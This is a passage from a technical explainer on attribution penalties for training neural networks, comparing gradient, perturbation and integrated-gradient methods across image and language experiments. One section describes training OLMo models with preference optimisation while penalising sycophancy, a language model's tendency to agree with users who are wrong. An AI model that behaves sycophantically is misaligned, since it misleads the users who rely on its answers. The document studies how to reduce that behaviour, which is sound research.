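The last two rows describe the same attribution, since completeness makes the integrated gradient of a single feature equal to the change in the output. The sampled version gives incorrect derivatives because it leaves out the movement of the kink. Deletion gives the correct ones with ordinary backpropagation, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous at its kinks.

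A penalty on integrated gradients along one direction does not need an integral. If the path changes only the penalized coordinate, two forward passes give the exact attribution and its exact derivative. Standard integrated gradients for images changes every pixel along the path at once, so deleting one pixel does not reproduce that pixel's attribution.

Finite differences also correct the average derivative of an input-gradient penalty. An earlier example spread the inputs of $\max(0,wx+b)$ evenly between $-1$ and 1, with $w=1$ and $b=0.5$. The exact derivative of the average penalty with respect to $b$ was 0.25, but double backpropagation gave 0. If each input takes a step of size $h$ to the right, the step crosses the kink for a fraction $h/2$ of the inputs. Let $t$ be how far past the kink the step ends, which is between 0 and $h$. The average derivative with respect to $b$ is then

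$$\frac12\int_0^h\frac th\cdot\frac1h\,dt=\frac14 ,$$

for any $h$ up to 0.5. Smaller steps make the estimate noisier, because fewer examples cross the kink and each contributes more. The standard deviation for one example is 0.5 at $h=0.5$, 1.3 at $h=0.1$ and 4.1 at $h=0.01$. Softplus has the same trade-off as $\beta$ grows.

A very small step is also prone to rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so a change of 0.01 in a score of that size may be lost to rounding.

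### What each perturbation constrains

For a linear readout, $s(z)=w\cdot z+b$, the choice of perturbation hardly matters. Fel and colleagues prove that these penalties and the gradient-based ones all equal $(w\cdot v)^2$ times a positive constant. The constant is 1 for the gradient, the average of $\langle z,v\rangle^2$ for gradient times input and deletion, the noise variance for noise, and twice the variance of $\langle z,v\rangle$ for shuffle. Penalties with different constants need different strengths $\lambda$, but all of them are zero exactly when $w\cdot v=0$. If some solution of the task satisfies this condition, they all select the same solutions.

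In a nonlinear network, deletion, shuffling and small noise constrain different properties of the function. The tent-shaped function $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ has the same output at 0 and at 1, so deleting $x$ by changing it from 1 to 0 gives zero penalty, even though the function depends on $x$ everywhere in between. Shuffling with replacement values spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives an average squared change of $1/12$, so training would flatten the tent. Small noise at $x=1$ also gives a positive penalty, which depends on the slope there.

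Deleting several features at once can also hide the model's reliance on them, because their effects can cancel. If two forbidden pixels both have the value 1 and a linear model gives them weights 1 and $-1$, removing both leaves the output unchanged. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel avoids this cancellation. The expected penalty is then $2\sigma^2$, which is the sum of the squared gradients times $\sigma^2$. For small noise, this estimates the masked input-gradient penalty from the model's outputs.

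The perturbation also has to change only the unwanted feature. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening program that should ignore the applicant's gender. Swapping in the gender coordinate from another applicant tests this only if the rest of the résumé stays the same. Otherwise the penalty also discourages the program from using legitimate information.

The cheapest version has no penalty term at all. The program trains on the perturbed activations with the usual labels, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a training step. For a linear readout and a squared loss, Fel and colleagues show that noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is equivalent to the penalty

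$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(w\cdot v)^2 .$$

Shuffling the coordinate along $v$ during training forces $w\cdot v$ to zero in the same setting. Always deleting the coordinate does not, because the weight along $v$ then receives no gradient and keeps its initial value. That weight would affect the output as soon as the coordinate was present again.

### Finite differences on ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used finite differences to train networks that resist small malicious changes to an image. They wanted Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the gradient of the loss $\ell$, but regarded double backpropagation as impractical for large networks. Their training step has four parts:

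1. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $g=\nabla_x\ell(x)$.
2. The program divides the gradient by its length to get a direction $d$, and holds $d$ constant from then on.
3. It runs the network on the shifted image $x+hd$, with $h=0.01$.
4. It adds a multiple of the squared difference quotient to the loss and runs a second ordinary backward pass.

The penalty is

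$$\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2\approx\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2^2 .$$

As with the constant weights $c_i$, holding $d$ constant does not affect the derivative of the squared norm, because $d$ points along the gradient and so already contains the weights that the chain rule requires.

The same method works with a mask. If $d$ is the gradient restricted to the forbidden pixels, divided by its length, the difference quotient approximates that length. One extra forward pass then covers all of these pixels.

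This method takes 78 linear operations for 16 layers, compared with 63 for double backpropagation, but Finlay and Oberman found it about 10% faster in practice for networks sized for handwritten digits and about 50% faster for CIFAR-10 networks. This is probably because libraries run ordinary forward and backward passes with highly optimised code, while the second pass of double backpropagation uses slower general routines.

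Their training times on CIFAR-10 fit the operation count. Ordinary training took 2.06 hours and training with the penalty took 5.08 to 5.22 hours, about 2.5 times as long. If "50% faster" means one and a half times the speed, double backpropagation would have taken nearly four times as long as ordinary training, as Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured for this penalty.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took 20.3 hours to train on four consumer GPUs without the penalty and 32.6 or 33.9 hours with it, depending on the penalty strength. Finlay and Oberman describe this as 50% more time, but their figures give 61% and 67%. They did not report an ImageNet run with double backpropagation for comparison.

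The error of the finite difference depends on how much the loss departs from a straight line between $x$ and $x+hd$, so the penalty also discourages sharp bends within that step. Finlay and Oberman argue that this makes the network more robust, because a ReLU network can have a small gradient at an image and still change quickly nearby.

The evidence for this benefit is indirect. With the stronger of two penalties on CIFAR-10, the average gradient norm fell from 3.05 to 0.35, and an estimate of the worst departure from a straight line over a distance of 0.5 fell from 1.80 to 0.02. These figures do not separate the effect of the finite difference from that of a smaller gradient. The finite-difference step, $h=0.01$, is also 50 times shorter than the distance of 0.5 used to estimate the departure.

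The choice of direction limits how much of the gating term the method restores. In the one-unit network, the input gradient of the raw output is zero when the unit is off, so the program takes no step. When the unit is on, the step increases the output and moves away from the kink. The step never crosses the kink in either case, so the bias gets no gradient. In a larger network, other units also affect the direction, so a step can switch some units on or off.

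### One random combination of the classes

For penalties on the input gradients of all $C$ classes, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, analysed the random projection mentioned earlier, which replaces the separate classes with one random combination of their scores. It rests on the identity

$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat v}\big[\|\hat v J\|^2\big],$$

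where $\hat v$ is a random unit vector with one entry per class and $J$ is the Jacobian, with one row per class. The product $\hat vJ$ is the input gradient of a single number, so the program runs the second backward pass once instead of once per class.

They also showed that the variance of a single-draw estimate, divided by the square of its average, is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$ for any network with $C$ classes. With ten classes this is 1.5, so the standard deviation of a single draw is at most about 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples with independent draws reduces this bound to about 12% of the true value when the examples have similar Jacobians.

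In a test on handwritten digits with batches of 100, one random draw per image gave almost the same accuracy and final Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training this small network that way took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest observed slowdown was a factor of about 2, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which matches the operation count for one double backpropagation.

The paper's formula for the estimate omits the factor $C$, although the algorithm includes it. A program based on the formula would apply a penalty 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet.

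This penalty makes every score less sensitive to every pixel. Multiplying $\hat vJ$ by a mask before squaring would restrict the penalty to forbidden pixels. Because of the random combination, it would then limit every class score's sensitivity to those pixels, whereas a penalty on the correct class's score does not constrain the other scores.

### Networks without biases

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* removes the bias from every layer so that integrated gradients need only one gradient evaluation.

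A network without biases scales its output with its input. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the result of every weight matrix by $\alpha$. A ReLU passes the factor on, because $\max(0,\alpha h)=\alpha\max(0,h)$, and so does max-pooling, because scaling does not change which value is largest. The factor therefore reaches the score:

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the input gradient at $\alpha x$ is the same as at $x$. Along the straight line from a zero reference to the input, every point is some $\alpha x$, so the gradient is constant and the integral is trivial:

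$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,0)=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial(\alpha x_i)}\,d\alpha=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input is then exactly integrated gradients, and it satisfies completeness.

The two-unit network has no biases. At $x=(1,2)$ its input gradient is $(1,0.5)$, so gradient times input is $(1,1)$, which sums to the output, 2. If the first unit had a bias of $-1.5$, the output would be 0.5, but the input gradient and gradient times input would stay the same. The unit would switch on only three quarters of the way along the line, so the integrated gradients would be $(0.25,0.25)$.

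The method also removes two problems with sampled attributions. No unit switches along the line, so the moving-kink error disappears and double backpropagation gives the correct derivative. Positive and negative gradients also cannot cancel along the line, so an attribution is zero only if the gradient or the feature's value is zero. The penalty does not cover the second case. Image programs usually subtract the average colour from every pixel, which makes a zero reference a uniform image of that colour, so a background pixel of exactly that colour receives no penalty.

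The researchers trained networks on ImageNet with and without bias terms. The last two columns show the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
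| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The researchers call the drop in accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG-16, but ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.4% to 8.9%, about a fifth more errors. They advise checking the drop for each network before adopting the method.

The change does not work for every network. Batch normalisation subtracts an average, which acts as a bias, so the researchers used a ResNet-50 variant designed to train without normalisation. Softplus, GELU and the softmax in a transformer's attention layers do not scale with their input, so the method excludes most current language models. A network without biases also always outputs zero for an input of zero, which could be a problem for some tasks.

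Training still needs a second backward pass, but only one per example instead of one per sample. Training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was timed with this penalty and with expected gradients using 32 references, on one Nvidia A100 GPU with a batch of two images.

| | Expected gradients, 32 references | Gradient times input without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | 1.12 s | 0.0086 s |
| GPU memory | 14.57 GB | 4.21 GB |

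The time differs by a factor of 130, but the operation count predicts a factor of only about 32. The measurements do not show where the remaining factor of four comes from, so the factor of 130 may not carry over to other programs. The choice of 32 references comes from the replication of the mortality experiment, and a ResNet-50 might need more or fewer.

The memory figures probably understate the difference in normal use. The 31 additional references add 10.4 GB for two images. If each adds the same amount, that is about 0.33 GB per reference, and nearly 3.9 GB of the total would be overhead that both methods share. A larger batch would increase the part that depends on the number of references, so the ratio would rise above 3.5.

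### Penalties at a late layer

Taking the attribution at a layer close to the output also shortens the second backward pass. If $r$ layers lie above that point, the penalty adds $2r$ operations to an ordinary training step. With 16 layers and $r=3$, the total is 37 instead of 63. In VGG-16, the three fully connected layers at the top do so few of the multiplications that a penalty on them would add about 1% to the arithmetic.

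If the layers below are frozen, the program can also store their activations, as Rieger and colleagues did for the skin-cancer images. A gradient penalty at the frozen boundary can use these stored activations because it doesn't require backpropagating to the pixels.

With a linear readout, the attribution along $v$ is the constant $w\cdot v$. The penalty $(w\cdot v)^2$ then depends only on the weights, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. Penalizing the gradient of the loss would be a poor choice here. Fel and colleagues show that with a squared loss, this penalty is proportional to the task loss times $(w\cdot v)^2$, so it is zero for any readout that fits the training data exactly, even one that uses only the forbidden concept.

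A late-layer penalty constrains how the readout uses a direction in the activations, not which pixels the network uses. If the encoder keeps training, it can satisfy the penalty by representing the same information along a different direction. For example, when Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed background direction in experiments with land birds and water birds, the direction that actually separated the two backgrounds moved away from it during training.

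They therefore recomputed the direction regularly, as the difference between the model's average activations on images of 64 birds on water and on images of the same birds on land. Each update takes a forward pass on 128 images, so updating every 100 training steps adds a forward pass on little more than one extra image per step, on average.

The interval between updates has to be short enough to follow changes in the encoder. With an update every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, the readout's reliance on the background dropped after each update and then grew again. The right interval depends on the learning rate, so an interval that works in one training run may fail in another. A frozen encoder avoids this problem because its representation of the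 background cannot change.

### Closed-form Jacobians

For a small part of a network, a program can compute the derivative from an explicit formula in the forward pass. With one hidden layer, the attribution is a sum over units that uses only weights and gates. An ordinary backward pass through this sum gives the penalty's exact gradient, including the gating term if the activation is smooth.

The same approach gives the whole Jacobian of a layer with input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and output weights $W_{\text{out}}$, which is $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(h))\,W_{\text{in}}$. If this matrix relates 10,000 learned features on each side instead of individual units, it has 100 million entries. But if a selection step keeps only the 32 strongest features on each side, the program needs to compute just 1,024 entries, because the rest are zero. Jacobian sparse autoencoders, introduced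 by Lucy Farnik and colleagues in 2025, use this saving to learn features whose connections through a layer are sparse.

Deeper networks also have a closed form. In an appendix, Hoffman and colleagues derive the gradient of the full Jacobian penalty for networks made of fully connected layers, and call the method cyclopropagation. For each layer $\ell$ it computes the product

$$\Omega^{(\ell)}=J^{(\ell-1)}\cdots J^{(1)}\;J^\top\;J^{(L)}\cdots J^{(\ell+1)},$$

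where $J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ and $J$ is that of the whole network. The factors go from layer $\ell-1$ down to the input, from the input up to the output, and from the output back down to layer $\ell+1$, which is where the name comes from. The derivative for the layer's weights is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W^{(\ell)}}\,\tfrac12\|J\|_F^2=\widetilde B^{(\ell)}\,\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big)^\top+\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(h^{(\ell)})\big)\,\big(\Omega^{(\ell)}\big)^\top ,$$

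with $\widetilde B^{(\ell)}$ the derivative for the biases. The first term is the gating term and the second is the path term, now summed over all classes. For ReLUs, $\widetilde B^{(\ell)}$ is zero in every layer, which agrees with the earlier result that a raw-score penalty gives the biases no gradient.

The method needs no random projections, but an efficient program would still carry $C$ vectors up through the network and $C$ vectors down, as double backpropagation does for $C$ classes. Hoffman and colleagues did not time the method. They derived it only for fully connected networks, although they expected similar formulas to exist for other architectures.

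Their published recursion for $\widetilde B^{(\ell)}$ also divides by the activation's slope, which is zero for an inactive ReLU. The same slope appears as a factor in the next layer's Jacobian, so the two cancel. Leaving both out of the code avoids dividing zero by zero.

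## When attribution penalties are compared, do the trained models differ?

If only a linear readout is trained on fixed activations, all the common attribution penalties produce the same model once their strengths match. When the hidden layers are trained too, the choice of penalty can change accuracy by several points, and in one experiment with language models it determined whether the method worked. The choice of which output to differentiate also matters, and published accounts of this do not always agree.

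### The gradient of the loss or of the score

A penalty on the gradient of the loss weakens as the network fits its labels, even if the network fits them with the forbidden feature. Suppose a two-class classifier's only input is a forbidden feature, equal to 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other. If its weight is $a$, the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by $a$ on every example, so the correct class has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The table gives the squared gradient for three possible outputs.

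| Weight on the forbidden feature | Difference between scores, $a^2$ | Sum of log-probabilities, $(1-2p)^2a^2$ | Loss, $(1-p)^2a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.4 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 0.001 |

The loss-gradient penalty peaks at about 0.08, when the weight $a$ on the forbidden feature is near 1.3. Increasing $a$ further lowers both the task loss and the penalty. At a penalty strength of 1, their sum falls steadily from $a=0$, so training keeps increasing $a$. If the penalty instead uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, training at the same strength stops at about $a=0.7$.

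Erion and colleagues, and later Fel and colleagues, attribute the loss-gradient penalty to Ross and colleagues, but Ross and colleagues' 2017 paper penalizes the gradient of the sum of log-probabilities.

The difference is larger with more classes. Let $s_k$ be the score of class $k$, $y$ the correct class and $K$ the number of classes. The two gradients are

$$\nabla\sum_k\log p_k=\sum_{k\ne y}(1-Kp_k)\,\nabla(s_k-s_y),\qquad \nabla\ell=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\nabla(s_k-s_y).$$

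If there are ten classes and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.0011. Ross's formula is zero when all classes are equally probable, so it has little effect on an untrained network, and a network can lower it by making less confident predictions.

Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. Summing over the classes and using the predicted class alone gave comparable results, though summing was slightly more stable. For a correctly classified example, the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability is as large as the gradient of the loss, so fading gradients apparently did little harm in their experiments.

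The penalty strength may explain this, since it was 1,000 in most experiments. At that strength, the loss-gradient penalty in the one-weight example rises to almost 80 before it falls. Gradient descent from zero stops at a weight of about 0.001, before the peak.

### Linear readouts

For a linear readout on fixed activations, all the penalties that Fel and colleagues compare reduce to $c\,(w\cdot v)^2$ with different constants $c$, so they share the same optimum if some readout minimises the task loss and has $w\cdot v=0$. The penalty is zero at that readout, so the total loss equals the lowest possible task loss, and any other minimiser of the total must also reach the lowest task loss with zero penalty. This holds for every positive penalty strength.

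For example, suppose two features both equal the label. Every readout with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits perfectly, and gradient descent from zero ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. With any of these penalties on feature 2, the only optimum is $(1,0)$.

The condition often fails in practice. Weight decay favors solutions that spread weight across equivalent features, so the best readout before the penalty usually relies on the forbidden one. The result then depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$ only through the product $\lambda c$. If the forbidden coordinate has mean zero and variance 4, the constant $c$ is 1 for the gradient penalty and 8 for the shuffle penalty, so a gradient penalty with $\lambda=0.8$ trains the same readout as a shuffle penalty with $\lambda=0.1$. Comparing the two at the same $\lambda$ would mostly measure the difference in $c$.

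Fel and colleagues tested this on their bird photographs by training only the readout on top of DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels. All seven penalties gave at least 95% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background with a linear readout, and at least 94% with a three-layer GELU readout. The theorem covers only linear readouts, so it doesn't apply to the GELU result.

### The direction can matter more than the penalty

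With the encoder frozen, the direction $v$ made a larger difference than the attribution formula. In a separate test with gradient times input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when $v$ was the difference between the average activations on water and on land, and about 80% when $v$ came from a logistic regression trained to detect the background.

A direction that detects the background well can be a poor one to penalise. Let the activations be $z=(c+n,\,n)$, where $c$ is the background, $1$ or $-1$, and $n$ is unrelated variation. The best detector is $z_1-z_2$, which equals $c$, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. But changing the background moves the activations along $(1,0)$. The readout $w=(1,1)$ has no component along $(1,-1)$, so a penalty along that direction is zero, even though the readout's score, $c+2n$, depends on the background. A penalty along $(1,0)$ would be nonzero.

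Fel and colleagues also tried a range of directions between the two extremes. The direction that best separates the backgrounds, relative to the variation around them, gave only 61% accuracy with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved towards the difference of averages and stayed level for some distance beyond it.

The effect was similar in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and in training every patient with the condition had a chest drain, so a readout could detect the drain instead. Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a readout trained on balanced data. Penalties along the annotated drain direction closed most of that gap. Directions built from features that a language model had judged spurious worked better when the penalty covered eight directions instead of one, and some of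 those readouts had higher worst-group accuracy than the balanced one. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### Two functions that separate the penalties

Once the function bends, different penalties can disagree completely about the same model. Consider a forbidden feature $t$ that is always 0 or 1 in the training data, equally often, and two functions of it:

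$$f_{\text{step}}(t)=5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.4)-5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.6),\qquad f_{\text{tent}}(t)=t-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.5).$$

The step is flat at both training values and rises from 0 to 1 between them. The tent is the same one used in the earlier sampling examples. The table shows the average squared penalty for each.

| Penalty | Step | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the training values | 0 | 1 |
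| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Deletion (setting $t$ to 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected gradients, exact | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected gradients, one sample | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A gradient penalty does not penalise the step, whose output depends entirely on the forbidden feature. Deletion and shuffle do not penalise the tent, whose dependence on $t$ would show only for values absent from the training data. The one-sample version of expected gradients penalises both.

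In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) give as their main objection to gradient penalties that, on their own, they constrain a model only near its training points. They trained a small network on two-dimensional points and penalised its slope along the second feature. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical near every training point, as the penalty required, but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened it.

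They also analysed Gaussian-process regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data. The output can change along the forbidden feature even when the slope is exactly zero at each training point, unless the fitted function is very smooth. The proof relies on approximations, so it is a better guide to the mechanism than to the size of the effect in a neural network.

### Training the whole vision model

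Fel and colleagues found larger differences between penalties when DINOv2 was fully trainable than when the encoder was frozen. At the last layer, the penalties gave worst-group accuracies within five points of one another, all far above that of ordinary training. At block 9, an intermediate layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% for gradient times input to 93.8% for shuffle.

Each group had 128 test images, so a single accuracy near 90% has a sampling error of between two and three points. Averaging over three training runs does not reduce this error, because the runs share the same test images. The ranking of the penalties at the last layer is therefore uncertain. The eight-point gap at block 9 is harder to attribute to chance, but the experiment doesn't show why gradient times input did worst there.

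The clearest difference was in the encoder, which kept representing the background under the gradient penalty and largely dropped it under gradient times input.

A model with two weights shows why the input factor allows this. The encoder represents the background with weight $e$ and the readout uses it with weight $g$, so the background contributes $g\,e$ to the score. The gradient penalty is $g^2$, which depends only on the readout. Gradient times input gives $(g\,e)^2$, which is zero if either weight is. Under gradient descent on this second penalty with very small steps, $g^2$ and $e^2$ fall at the same rate, so the smaller weight falls to zero while the larger one does not. Starting from $g=1$ and $e=2$, $g$ falls to zero and $e$ settles at about 1.7, and swapping the starting values swaps the result.

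Fel and colleagues tested this by multiplying the gradient through the input factor by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. At $\rho=0$ only the readout can respond to the penalty, and at $\rho=1$ the penalty is the usual one. As $\rho$ increased, the encoder kept representing the background until $\rho$ reached a critical value, then abruptly stopped representing it along the original direction.

The two-number model also has such a threshold. The quantity $e^2-\rho g^2$ stays constant during training, so the encoder drops the background when $\rho$ exceeds the starting value of $e^2/g^2$. In the experiment, the threshold was lower for stronger penalties. The two-number model cannot reproduce this because it has no task loss.

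Integrated gradients and deletion also contain the input factor, so the encoder has the same option with them. Shuffle contains the difference between two examples' coordinates, which the encoder can shrink by making the coordinates similar across examples.

### Sycophancy in language models

The largest difference between penalties comes from an experiment by Fel and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They trained OLMo 3 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the model favour the better one. In each pair, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the other.

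Sycophancy was measured as how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after being told the answer was wrong. Preference training increased this rate, although a language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training pairs. Removing pairs that seemed sycophantic therefore helped little.

The score being attributed was the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the better reply. The penalty used its attribution along a sycophancy direction in the activations after block 17 of 32, which was recomputed every 10 training steps. With gradient times input, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, while the average score on six benchmarks rose almost as much as with ordinary training. The result also held for models of 13B and 32B parameters, with similar penalty strengths. It is least certain for the largest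 model, because ordinary training raised its sycophancy less, leaving a smaller effect to remove.

The shuffle and noise penalties reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of the benchmark gains, much as a lower learning rate did. Fel and colleagues suspect that these penalties need examples of the behaviour in the data, whereas gradient times input changes the direction of the update itself. They did not test this explanation directly.

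Part of the difference may come from activations that are not centred on zero. In the linear case, the constant for gradient times input includes the squared mean of $\langle z,v\rangle$, while the constant for shuffle depends only on the variance. If the sycophancy coordinate has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1, the constants are 9.01 and 0.02, so a shuffle penalty would need to be about 450 times stronger to have the same effect. This cannot explain why the noise penalty failed, because its constant depends only on the size of the noise.

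Much of the reduction in sycophancy seems to come from changes to the encoder. Fel and colleagues took the model from ordinary preference training and replaced some of its blocks with the corresponding blocks from the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive blocks ending at or just after the penalty layer recovered about three quarters of the reduction, while replacing single blocks above the penalty layer recovered none. A newly trained linear probe could still detect sycophancy in the activations, so the encoder had not erased the concept.

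Preventative steering, which adds a constant multiple of the direction to the activations during training, gave moderate results. It should have no effect on a linear readout with a bias, because the bias can absorb a constant shift. This is another sign that the linear analysis does not carry over to the language-model experiment.

### Gradient penalties against perturbed training images

Heo and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with training on images whose forbidden pixels had been changed, which keeps the usual labels and adds no attribution term. They changed the pixels in three ways:

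- Random noise, averaged over several draws.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in seven steps for the change that most increases the loss.
- Interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes the range of scores that any change up to a given size could produce, then trains on the worst case.

They also combined the last two with the gradient penalty. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs.

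| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The decoy digits make Decoy MNIST harder by filling half of the image, instead of a small corner, with a colour that reveals the label. The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones without using the background. The skin task uses the images with coloured patches that Rieger and colleagues studied.

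On decoy digits, the gradient penalty did about as well as PGD or IBP alone, and combining it with either one did far better than using either method by itself. The step and tent functions suggest this result, because the gradient penalty misses different dependences than PGD and IBP do.

On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty averages 60.2% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so its gap to PGD could be due to chance. The plant results are more consistent, but the plant test images had their backgrounds replaced with a constant colour. This changes the forbidden pixels, so the test may favour methods trained on such changes.

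A second plant test added random noise to the background. With weak noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% with the gradient penalty alone and 67.2% with the penalty and PGD combined. With noise 30 times larger, the figures were 34.8% and 50.8%. The wider gap is expected, because the gradient penalty constrains the network only close to each training image, and larger noise moves the images farther away.

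Heo and colleagues also tested six classes from ImageNet, starting from a pretrained ResNet-18. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while accuracy was 93.8% with PGD and 94.6% with the combination. The combination had the highest score on a measure of how much more the network depends on the object than on the forbidden region.

This evidence is limited because the researchers were testing their own method. The gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy of 46.2% on decoy digits is also in doubt, because a separate table of penalty strengths gives 28.1% at its best setting. That 28.1% and the corresponding average accuracy, 64.1%, both match the main table's figures for an unrelated baseline, so there may have been a copying error. The combinations are far ahead under either figure.

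Random noise did poorly on decoy digits, and a linear example from the same paper explains why. Suppose $D$ forbidden features all equal the label, and the one legitimate feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds noise of variance 1 to each forbidden feature, the legitimate feature gets a share $K/(K+D)$ of the total weight. For $K=10$, this share is 91% with one forbidden feature and 2.5% with 392, half the pixels of a digit image.

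A gradient penalty behaves the same way here, although Heo and colleagues present this as a drawback of perturbation methods. By the linear result, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds the penalty $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$, which is a gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. Either method would give the legitimate feature 90% of the weight at a strength of about 350. In practice, though, $\lambda$ can be 350 without changing any image, while noise with that variance has a standard deviation of about 19 and would obscure an ordinary image.

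On the decoy digits, a penalty on integrated gradients gave only 17.6% worst-group accuracy, and CDEP, the contextual-decomposition penalty of Rieger and colleagues, gave 10.0%, no better than ordinary training. A penalty on attention maps in a small vision transformer gave 8.1%, the same as that network without a penalty. Combining PGD with the integrated-gradients penalty gave 62.1%, and combining it with CDEP gave 64.2%. Both were better than PGD alone but well below PGD combined with a plain gradient penalty.

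These results conflict with earlier ones in which CDEP beat the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues point out that they used networks without pretraining and a different accuracy measure, and that their decoy covers much more of the image. The poor result for integrated gradients comes from one dataset, and the method depends on the reference image and the number of points along the line.

### Does lowering one attribution lower the others?

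For a linear readout it does, because every attribution penalty is the same quantity times a constant. In a nonlinear network the guarantee runs in one direction only. If the reference differs from the input only in the forbidden coordinate, completeness makes the integrated gradient equal to the change in the output. Averaging before squaring can never give more than squaring before averaging, so

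$$\mathbb E\big[G^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{x'}\big[(f(x)-f(x'))^2\big]\;\ge\;\varphi^2 .$$

The left term is the one-sample penalty on expected gradients, the middle term is the shuffle penalty, and the right term is the square of the exact expected-gradients attribution $\varphi$. Training that brings the one-sample penalty close to zero must therefore lower the other two. The reverse does not hold, since the three values for the tent are 0.5, 0 and 0. The gradient at the training points does not fit into this chain, because the step function makes it zero without lowering the others.

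Some experimental evidence, mostly from attribution maps, suggests that penalizing one attribution method also affects others. Erion and colleagues saw this among gradient methods in their ImageNet maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues made gradients more stable, but the stability often did not carry over to attention-based attributions. On the bird photographs, Fel and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, a map built from the gradients at a late layer, spread over the background after ordinary training and concentrated on the bird after training with gradient times input.

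Masking part of an image is a stronger test because it measures the output directly. Fel and colleagues trained two readouts on the same photographs of chainsaws, with penalties that made one rely on the saw and the other on the wood. Masking the wood lowered the wood readout's score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. The saw readout's score fell by about 63% when they masked the saw. In this case, penalties on internal directions changed how the model responded to the pixels.

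Heo and colleagues measured the gradients that remained after training on the decoy digits. The gradient penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, while IBP, which does not penalise gradients, left it at 6.7. But the gradient penalty also shrank the gradients on the digit. Relative to those, the decoy's gradient was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with IBP. The gradient-penalised network therefore looks about 3,000 times less reliant on the decoy than the IBP network in absolute terms, but five times more reliant in relative terms. Their worst-group accuracies were almost the same, at 46.2% with the gradient penalty and 47.6% with IBP.
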